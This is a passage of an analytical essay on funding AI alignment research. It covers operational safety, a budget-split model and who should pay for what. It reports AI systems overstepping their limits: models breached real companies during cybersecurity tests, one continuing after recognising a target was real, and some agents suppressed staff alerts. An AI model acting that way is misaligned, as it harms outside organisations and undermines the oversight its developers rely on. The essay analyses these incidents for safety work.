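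The agents also tended to choose familiar methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used essentially the same training method, from an influential earlier paper. When the researchers accepted only ideas that another model judged novel, the winning methods became more original and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the open-ended audits, the novel method did much better than the usual one against power-seeking but worse against flattery.

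If funders keep rewarding whoever produces the most results, cheap AI agents will make the imbalance worse, because one person will be able to use them to produce hundreds of improvements on known faults. But they could also free people to work on problems that agents cannot score. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Deciding what to measure would then be a larger part of people's work. Funders could encourage this by no longer paying people for searches that agents do well.

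### Managers can count the wrong things too

People who expect to manage alignment indefinitely are exposed to the same bias, because tests passed and incident reports filed are easy to count. The automated research study shows how little a pass can mean. Every method had to pass a check that it had not damaged the model's general abilities. All ten passed, but the models became worse at following instructions in every case, and in five cases their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers explain this in an appendix, but someone who saw only the ten passes would not know.

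A company's tests can also miss the failure that matters most. After its models gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but passing them would provide little evidence about the next unfamiliar failure.

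Counting reports has a similar weakness. Suppose a regulator praises companies for filing many incident reports. One company files 400 about minor errors, while another spends the same effort finding out why a single agent escaped from its test environment. The first company looks more diligent, although the second may have learned more. If the regulator praised low numbers instead, both companies would have a reason to file fewer reports.

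A more useful figure would be the share of serious failures that earlier tests had predicted. If a company discovers ten serious failures in a year and its tests had predicted three, the other seven show where its testing is weak. The company could inflate this figure by predicting every possible failure, so an outsider would also have to count the false alarms.

Managers do have one advantage over theorists. If they measure the wrong thing, common failures will keep happening and somebody will probably notice, whereas a theorist who works on the wrong problem may not find out before the theory is needed.

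### What funders could do

Longer grants would directly address the selection Wentworth describes. In the earlier example, three years of annual renewals would leave fewer than one of the original 50 people on the hard problem. If funders gave everyone three years to produce a single result, about 24 would remain, compared with 50 on the easy problem.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) found some support for this in the life sciences. They compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives long-term freedom, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The Institute's scientists published nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations, but also more papers that drew few citations. The Institute chooses exceptional people and supports them generously, so the length of its grants may explain only part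 of the difference.

A commenter on *What just happened?* described the opposite arrangement in AI safety, where small grants and training programmes push junior researchers to start experiments on about their third day. The commenter thought many of them should first spend six weeks learning why the problem matters, and suspected that supervisors would welcome this more than the researchers expect. If so, a funder could help by telling applicants that reading time is acceptable.

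Funders could also ask other researchers to judge work whose value no benchmark measures. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 American medical research grants and found that those with better peer-review scores later produced more publications, citations and patents. But in an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals. A panel of alignment researchers might likewise favour the approaches its members already use. Funders could reduce this risk by letting one enthusiastic reviewer approve a project that the others would reject.

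Prizes pay for results without requiring the funder to choose a researcher in advance. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Wentworth's Alice abandons. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The problem remains unsolved, but the contest drew people to a hard question that had no benchmark. ARC could run the contest because its researchers understood the problem well enough to recognise a useful partial answer. Prizes are less suitable for work that takes years, since most people need an income in the meantime.

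None of these methods rewards a researcher for deciding not to do something harmful. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, said in reply to Ngo that his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and kept quiet about them. The group received almost no credit for this and for some years had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has grown since 2026. One commenter suggested publishing such ideas in coded form and revealing them once somebody else made the same discovery. Others replied that proving an idea was good would take a lot of work. Funders could more easily ask applicants which projects they had rejected because of the risks, and treat a convincing answer as evidence of good judgement.

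A large funder could also test which grant terms produce better alignment research. It could take 60 promising applicants with similar proposals, give 30 of them, chosen at random, three-year grants, and offer the rest the same amount in annual instalments that depend on results. After five years, reviewers could judge the work without knowing which terms each person had received. Some of the most important results might take longer to recognise, but the funder would learn within three years whether annual renewals lead people to avoid hard problems.

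## Is operational and sociotechnical safety work undervalued?

People who expect alignment to need managing indefinitely think researchers and funders overlook the everyday work of running AI systems safely. Some of this work is operational, such as limiting a model's permissions, logging its actions, configuring the computers it runs on, responding to incidents and managing contractors. The rest is sociotechnical work, which means studying how safety depends on the model's users, operators and institutions as well as the model itself.

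Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. Operational staff cap each payment at $5,000, keep a log that the agent can't alter, and make sure somebody can block its account at night. A sociotechnical researcher might study the clerk who approves larger payments. After six months without an error, the clerk may approve everything without reading it. The company has then lost a safeguard, although the model and the software haven't changed.

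Organisations that test AI need operational work too. METR sorts its data and login credentials into four levels of sensitivity. Published transcripts are at the lowest level, credentials for unreleased models are at the third, and information such as a developer's training methods and internal incidents is at the top. A developer would be unwise to share its secrets with an evaluator that didn't do this sorting, even though the work produces no research findings.

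### The case for looking beyond the model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four co-authors, 2016) classified accidents by where the technical design had gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the earlier paper's categories with real cases and found that the categories left out much of what had happened.

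The category of safe exploration concerns the harm a system can do while it is still learning. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator in the car was looking at a phone. Accident investigators found that Uber's managers rarely checked how operators behaved, although they could, and blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the automatic steering but relied on it too much to react.

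In a third case, a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a system that would use IBM's Watson to recommend treatments. Privacy laws prevented the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The system's advice was often too general to be useful, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients.

Better software would have helped in both car crashes, since a car that recognised the pedestrian would not have needed an alert operator. Raji and Dobbe reply that these cars were in effect still being tested on public roads. Everyone expected the software to fail sometimes, so safety depended on the people and procedures around it. Raji and Dobbe chose only a handful of cases, which can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

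Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned a similar argument into a plan for testing. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, divide evaluation into three layers:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Example: misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its technical parts | How often does the model state falsehoods? |
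| Human interaction | People using the model for a real purpose | Do readers believe the falsehoods, and does a label help? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Do people lose trust in the news media? |

A model could do badly at the first layer and cause little harm because readers check its output. It could also do well there and still cause harm if people trust it so much that they believe its rare mistakes.

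Weidinger and colleagues collected all the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most assessed capabilities, and few assessed human interaction or systemic impact. The collection may have missed some evaluations, and it predates most work on AI agents. But Strauss and colleagues, who later counted papers, also found that companies published little about the effects of products already in use.

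Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader claim in March 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence elsewhere, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

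They apply this mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for other failures. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The distinction matters for alignment because a model that deliberately deceives its developers doesn't do so for lack of context. Changing the model might remove that tendency, but adding an email scanner would not.

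### How models from three companies reached real systems

But context also matters for alignment, as tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google showed in 2026. All three had used a contractor, Irregular, to test their models' hacking abilities against fictional companies.

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environments connected. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported a fourth incident, which happened in January but went unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic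 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its AI models had breached another company during testing. Irregular told CNN that the breach involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said that Gemini stopped by itself each time, and that the company had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*).

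Anthropic considers the Claude Opus 4.7 case the most serious of the three it described in July. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. The table lists what went wrong and what might have prevented it.

| Failure | Better theory | Better training | Better operations |
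|---|---|---|---|
| The test environment had an internet connection | No | No | Yes, by checking every connection before the test |
| The fictional company shared its name with a real website | No | No | Yes, by looking up the name |
| The instructions set no limits on where Claude could search | No | Perhaps, if Claude had learned to assume limits | Yes, by listing the permitted systems |
| Nobody noticed the runs until the July review | No | No | Yes, by monitoring tests live and reading the logs |
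| Claude realised the company was real and continued | Perhaps, by explaining when a model will stop | Yes | Only by cutting Claude off from outside |
| The test ran without the safeguards on released models | No | No | Partly, by blocking outside traffic while leaving Claude's abilities intact |

Better operations would have been the most reliable way to prevent the breach, since closing the internet connection would have been enough by itself. Theory would have helped least, because even a mathematical proof that the test was safe would probably have rested on the assumption, shared by everyone involved, that there was no such connection.

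But the number of rows exaggerates the importance of operations, because a faulty procedure is easier to split into separate mistakes than a model's decision to continue is. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the company was real, but in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. A model that reliably stopped once it recognised that its target was real would also limit the damage in the next badly configured test, whatever the mistake was. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a newer research model did stop at this point, though Anthropic warns against reading much into this because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

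In July, Anthropic judged its cyber incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by August it was describing the behaviour as misalignment, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anderson Morris's *Google's AI model Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the company's case showed the importance of training models to act responsibly. So a company can need both operational and alignment fixes after the same incident.

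The cases also show why Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to look beyond individual models. A fault at one contractor affected several leading developers, and none of them would have found the pattern by testing its own model more thoroughly. Irregular also ran the test behind a separate OpenAI incident, according to ComplexDiscovery. If someone had noticed Anthropic's January incident at the time and traced it to the connection, Irregular could probably have fixed the problem before Gemini's test in May.

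### Why this work gets little credit

Operational safety work is often harder to publish than a new training method. An engineer who spends a month checking the network connections of a test environment may prevent a break-in, but few conferences would accept the resulting checklist. A funder would also struggle to tell whether the work had made a difference, because the only visible result is that nothing happened.

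The work also needs data that only companies hold. Outsiders could not have studied the clerk in the earlier example without access to the payment system, and they learned about Google's May incident only in September. Companies may not want to collect some of this data. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a developer built the best possible test of whether criminals could use its model for hacking, it might discover that they could. If it could not prevent this, releasing the model would mean knowingly releasing a hacking tool, so the developer would be more comfortable not finding out.

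They also think people keep treating safety as a property of the model because it would be convenient if it were. Companies could establish that a model was safe and release it, researchers could rely on the technical methods they already know, and courts could easily decide who was responsible when something went wrong. If safety also depends on users and operators, responsibility is much harder to assign.

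Some researchers also doubt that this work will matter for systems far more capable than today's. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may see little point in studying how bank clerks use a payments agent. This judgement is reasonable for some sociotechnical research, but it can lead people to neglect the operations their own experiments depend on.

### The divide between safety and ethics research

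Much of the academic research on deployed AI belongs to AI ethics, a field concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms. AI safety researchers have concentrated more on controlling advanced systems and preventing catastrophe. Some people in AI ethics think speculation about catastrophe diverts attention and money from people AI already harms. People in AI safety commonly complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to act on.

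Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed.

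Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51%. Chains of up to five collaborations also connected fewer safety–ethics pairs than expected, 16.9% compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

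The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide, because Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to classify authors and to identify their collaborations. Two people who wrote all their papers together would automatically be placed in the same field. The other 2,328 authors, just over half, had a mixed record, which suggests that many active researchers have at least some contact with both subjects.

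The study also calls the links between the fields fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, as happens in most fields.

There is still fairly good evidence of a divide, though a smaller one. Ethics papers slightly outnumbered safety papers, so the study isn't evidence that sociotechnical research is scarce, although two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and some ethics papers are purely technical. The problem is more likely that researchers who know how people use automated systems in hospitals and police departments seldom work with those who study deceptive models. The study is little help in judging operational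 work, because most of that work never becomes a conference paper.

### Would companies do it anyway?

Companies have commercial reasons to run their systems well. Customers won't keep paying for an agent that deletes or leaks their files, and a break-in can bring lawsuits. Investors also see a market in this work, and put $80 million into Irregular in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. A charity that funded ordinary product security would mostly be replacing money that companies would have spent anyway.

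The objection is weaker where somebody else bears the cost of a failure. Suppose a yearly check of test environments costs $200,000 and removes a 10% chance of a break-in. The break-in would cost the developer $1 million and its victims $4 million. The check would save the developer an average of $100,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it. With the victims' losses included, the average saving is $500,000 a year. Lawsuits could make the developer bear more of the cost, but only if the victims find out about the break-in. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations whose systems its models had entered, neither had detected the activity.

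Developers also have little commercial reason to help competitors avoid the same mistake, though some do. Anthropic published its findings within a week of discovering the first three incidents and encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Irregular promised a paper on how to run such tests safely. But such sharing depends on goodwill, and the lessons came after models from several developers had reached real companies.

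### Would it work on far more capable systems?

A more fundamental objection is that procedures stop working once an AI system is clever enough to defeat them. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals for regulating AI fail to address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

Events in 2026 give this objection some support. Claude reached the internet through a connection that people had left open by mistake, which checking the settings would have prevented. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and the same check might not have stopped them. OpenAI has also reported agents suppressing the alerts that its staff relied on.

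One reply is that people still have to get safely through the period before such systems exist. If they intend to use weaker AI to help with alignment research, as Jan Leike does, they need test environments that work and records they can trust. A developer that can't reliably disconnect a test from the internet is unlikely to carry out a more complicated safety plan correctly.

A solution to alignment would still need good operations. Suppose researchers invent a training method that reliably makes a model honest, but an engineer applies it to the wrong version of the model. The version people use could still be dishonest, even though the method works. Raji and Dobbe likewise argue that, in engineering generally, mistakes in building and maintaining a system can cause an accident even when the theory behind it is sound.

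These replies justify operational work during the transition and as part of a solution, but they don't show that procedures could contain a superintelligent system trying to escape. If a system could defeat every available safeguard, the only useful operational decision would be not to run it. Good logs and well-trained staff could even be harmful if they gave managers the confidence to run it anyway.

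### What remains neglected

The objections remove much of the list. Companies will mostly pay for the reliability of their own products, and procedures that depend on a cooperative model will lose value as models become more capable. The strongest remaining case is for work on internal tests, where a failure mainly harms outsiders, and on shared contractors, where one mistake can affect several developers. Almost nobody outside the companies can study how staff supervise agents over months, or when the staff stop paying attention. Researchers also need to design permissions, logs and isolation for models that may try to defeat these safeguards, and this work overlaps with AI control.

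Some of this work is easier to measure than its lack of prestige suggests. With the developer's consent, an outside group could secretly introduce one fault, such as an open connection or a missing log, into each of 20 test environments while no model is running. It would count how many the staff found during their normal preparations. If they found 15, the developer would know that its checks miss about a quarter of such faults. It could repeat the exercise with new faults after changing its procedures.

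## How should a budget be divided when the right view is uncertain?

Funders have to divide their money between solving and managing alignment before anyone knows which view is right. A simple model can show what a sensible division depends on. The model is an original illustration, not a published result, and nobody has measured its inputs.

### A model with two possibilities

Suppose that with probability *p*, AI failures come early and people can correct them, so only management work helps. Otherwise, the decisive failure is hidden or irreversible, and only solution work helps. In either case, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−*k* × share), where share is the fraction of the budget spent on the kind of work that helps and *k* determines how fast returns diminish.

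If *k* is 3, half the budget gives a 78% chance of success, and the other half adds only 17 percentage points. If *k* is 1, half the budget gives a 39% chance, and the other half adds 24 points.

The overall chance of success is highest when the last dollar spent on each kind of work adds the same amount. The share for solution work is then:

1/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / (2*k*)

Solution work gets none of the budget if the result is below 0 and all of it if the result is above 1. The table shows the best share for solution work.

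| Chance that management is what helps (*p*) | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 28% |

Paul Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That would put *p* at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, though he was answering a slightly different question.

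When returns diminish quickly, it is better to split the budget, because the last dollars spent on the likelier view achieve little. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and management has the whole budget. If *k* is 3, moving 1% of the money to solution work loses about 0.1 percentage points of success and gains about 0.6. If *k* is 1, the same move loses 0.3 points and gains 0.2, so the money should stay where it is.

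A larger budget has the same effect as a larger *k*. If the whole field's budget tripled, as philanthropic funding was expected to do in 2026, *k* would rise from 1 to 3. Someone who put *p* at 0.8 should then raise solution work's share from zero to 27%, even if their view of alignment hasn't changed.

Avoiding an extreme split matters more than finding the exact best one. With *p* at 0.7 and *k* at 3, the best split gives an 80% chance of success, an even split gives 78%, and spending everything on management gives 67%.

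### What changes when the assumptions do

The model assumes that both kinds of work are equally productive. Suppose instead that *k* is still 3 for management but only 1 for solution work, so that even the entire budget would give solution work a 63% chance of success. With *p* at 0.7, the best share for solution work then falls from 36% to 26%. The share falls to zero if the entire budget would give solution work less than about a 29% chance. A funder who believes that survival may depend on solution work can therefore still reasonably decline to fund it.

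The formula applies to the whole field's budget, not one funder's. Suppose the field will have $1 billion, and the best share for solution work is 36%, or $360 million. If other funders are already spending $200 million on solution work and $700 million on management, someone with the last $100 million should give all of it to solution work, even if they think management is more likely to be the right approach. Funders need to tell one another their plans, since several could notice the same gap and overfill it. They also need to agree on what counts as solution work, which is hard to do from current grant lists.

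Some work helps in both cases. An interpretability method, for example, might explain why models deceive people and also help a company check its next model. At the best split between the two kinds of specialised work, the last dollar is worth the same in either. The next dollar should therefore go to shared work if it is more than half as useful as specialised work in each case. If it is 60% as useful, the best budget in the main example is about 85% shared work and the rest management, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%.

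This is a strong argument for shared work, but it gives applicants a reason to claim that all their work is shared. A funder could ask them to name one result that would help if failures are correctable and another that would help if they aren't. If applicants can name only one, their project may still be worth funding, but as specialised work.

### When theory needs more time

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the value of work depends greatly on when people do it. We are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so early research may address the wrong risk, or a problem that better tools would later make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He argued that work that redirects a field, trains people or attracts more of them is worth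 more when done early, because the benefits last longer or compound.

Research can also have what Ord calls serial depth, where each stage has to wait for the one before. Ten mathematicians can't necessarily do in one year what one would do in ten. This is a reason to start on theory early, though Ord was less certain of it than of his other points.

When he wrote that, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. By March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* put his own median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive 3 to 100 years after publication. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about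 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

In the model, a 20% chance that theory arrives too late reduces the best share for solution work from 36% to 32%. The reduction could be larger, because people most need theory when a dangerous system appears abruptly, which may also be when they have the least time. If theory has a 50% chance of being too late in that situation, its best share falls to 24%. Automated research could shorten the wait, but only for problems that researchers have stated precisely enough to hand over.

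Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for transformative AI arriving soon. But he thinks people who already specialise in AI risk may focus on this too much, and probably undervalue work that needs five or more years. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for when transformative AI might arrive. His examples of such work include founding a research field, completing a PhD and training students. People who do this work also have the advantage that they can often change what they work on as the evidence changes.

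Management work can also give theory more time. Suppose supervisors slow or stop the riskiest projects, and this reduces the chance that theory comes too late from 50% to 20%. Theory would then be a better investment, and the best share for solution work would rise from 24% to 32%. Management would also be worth more than in the simple model, which leaves out this benefit. But the delay helps theory only if someone funds theorists to work during it.

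### Dividing computing power

An AI company also has to decide how to divide its computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can use its computing power to make its AI more capable, make it safer or serve customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Over the 18 months he models, the company's AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. If the company goes at full speed, the chance of losing control of the AI in that time is 75% in his main scenario and 25% in a milder one.

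Gan then has a regulator move computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive in the 18 months. With the extra safety work concentrated early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Early work helps more because knowledge gained in the second month reduces the danger in every later month.

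These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose his model's safety productivity to match another judgement in that example. In the main version, safety knowledge never goes out of date, whereas Ord's point about nearsightedness suggests that some early work will turn out to be on the wrong problem. The main version also assumes that the danger ends when the AI reaches its final level, which is close to assuming the solution view. When Gan tests a version in which some danger continues, his answer about who should give up computing power hardly changes.

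In the model, slowing down could help by giving people more time to learn about safety before AI reaches each new level. Gan assumes that half of the company's initial rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff can learn from things like studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, but it also delays each new level of AI by taking computing power from capability research.

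At the allocation Gan uses for comparison, moving computing power from capability research to safety research reduces the danger 25% more than moving the same amount from customer use. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as he assumes, because people then spend longer exposed to dangerous systems without learning enough to make up for it.

Slowing capability research also delays better products for customers. Whether it is better to take extra computing power for safety from customers or from that research depends on how much of the company's computing power customers could use once the research is finished. If they could use more than Gan's break-even point of 63.5%, the extra should come from customers. If they could use less, some should come from capability research too.

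His result supports putting more computing power into safety soon, if his assumptions are roughly right. But the model includes only one kind of safety knowledge, so it doesn't show how to divide the safety share between theory and monitoring.

### Planning for easy and hard scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a "portfolio approach" based on three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build it.

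Anthropic planned to concentrate on the intermediate scenario, where research was most likely to change the outcome. If alignment proved easy, the company might help policymakers with AI's wider effects. It would produce evidence and raise the alarm if the problem proved unsolvable.

The simple model supports this emphasis. Adding a case in which everything goes well anyway, or one in which neither kind of work helps, doesn't change the best split between solution and management work. That split depends only on the relative probability of the cases where they help. But the model leaves out the ability to recognise the danger and stop development, which is needed in the pessimistic scenario, so part of the budget should fund that separately.

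Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. It therefore proposed to assume that the pessimistic scenario might be true until there was enough evidence to rule it out. The rule is sensible, but a company that earns its money from AI is badly placed to decide when the evidence is sufficient. That is a reason for someone else to fund this part of the portfolio.

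AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside diversify across research problems instead of scenarios. In 2022, they rated problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Training models not to seek more power than they need scored highest on importance and neglectedness, but middling on tractability. They rated making models resist inputs designed to fool them as equally important and tractable, but much less neglected because many researchers were already working on it.

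One argument for diversifying, by analogy with an investment portfolio, is that a single researcher can sensibly bet on one promising approach, but a whole field that does so has nothing left if the approach fails. The analogy is imperfect because investors often accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe should want the best chance of success. Diminishing returns are a better reason to diversify. In the simple model, the mixture gives the highest chance of success, even without a preference for avoiding risk.

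Diversification can go too far if a project needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything. Suppose a theory institute and an incident investigation board each need $50 million. A funder that has $60 million and gives them $30 million each may get nothing from either. It should fully fund one and look for another funder to support the other.

### What experts say they would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Participants rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they considered whether an extra $10 million over two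 years would produce significant, measurable progress. Both scores ran from 1 to 5, and the survey team ranked the areas by multiplying each area's average importance and tractability scores.

Research on which abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, with 21.25 out of 25. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or deceiving people, also scored well. Six of the top ten areas involved improving such evaluations. Monitoring and oversight of AI agents came fourth with 19.70.

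Eight areas were rated highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some were about security, such as protecting the keys to a model's parameters, and others were about understanding models deeply, such as eliciting latent knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. But the only ones they specifically recommend for two to five years from now are in security, so work on deep understanding has no obvious funder.

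The ranking is a useful guide to what a small grant might achieve quickly, but it is weak evidence for favouring management over theory, because the two-year limit puts slow research at a disadvantage. The survey also left out governance and sociotechnical work, so it does not show whether incident investigation or improved regulation would be a better use of the money.

A few more respondents could also change individual ratings, since only three people rated the importance of the top area and nine rated agent monitoring. The researchers mostly recruited people who had published papers in these areas and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. People tend to believe in their own subject, which may help explain why 52 of the 53 participants found at least one area both important and tractable.

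### Who should pay for what

The best split for the field may differ from the best split for each organisation in it. In the following hypothetical example, four groups spend a total of $1 billion, and 36% of it goes to solution work, although no group devotes 36% of its own budget to that work.

| Who pays | Budget | Share for solution work | Amount for solution work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | $500 million | 20% | $100 million |
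| Governments | $250 million | 30% | $75 million |
| Philanthropists | $200 million | 70% | $140 million |
| Universities | $50 million | 90% | $45 million |
| Total | $1 billion | 36% | $360 million |

Of the four, only a company can change how it trains its models, monitor them as they work inside the company and stop a run immediately. It should fund that management work first and increase the budget as it runs more agents. A fixed percentage of research spending won't be enough if the company doubles its agents without hiring more people to respond to alerts.

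Companies also have computing power that most outside researchers cannot afford. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into aligning superintelligence, over four years. Gan cites an Anthropic figure showing that about 6% of research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic does less than OpenAI. A company could make its safety share easier to judge by publishing it every quarter, with theory and monitoring listed separately.

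A government can make companies submit to inspection and can bring together programmes too large for other funders. It should therefore pay for supervisors, or charge the industry for them, before it funds research that others would support anyway. Its research money can then go to slow, expensive projects, including the research into deep understanding that did poorly under the survey's two-year test. *Expert Survey*, a web summary from IAPS, the think tank behind the survey, recommends that American agencies use direct grants, tax incentives and subsidies. It also suggests that they list research gaps as official priorities, which costs little and may persuade others to invest.

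Philanthropists can support work that has no customers and that no law requires. They are therefore well suited to funding theory, as well as independent evaluators and investigators, who shouldn't depend on the companies they examine. They can also move quickly with small sums. In July 2023, Manifund's grantmakers gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, its first funding, and $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. Neuronpedia went on to make interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use, and Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund picked these examples from its successes, so they don't show how often small grants lead to such results.

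Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Returns diminish here too, since each grantmaker knows only so many people and subjects. A large foundation could give 20 researchers $100,000 each to distribute and keep its own staff for grants that need months of checking.

A university can let people work on a problem for years without a product and publish what they find. It can also train researchers who may later join any of the other groups. It is therefore well suited to alignment theory and to studies of how organisations respond to AI failures. But few universities can train a leading model or see a company's records. To study agents in use, a university needs a company to grant access or a government to require it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that public funders subsidise access to leading models.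 This would help with experiments but would not give researchers the internal records they need to study incidents.
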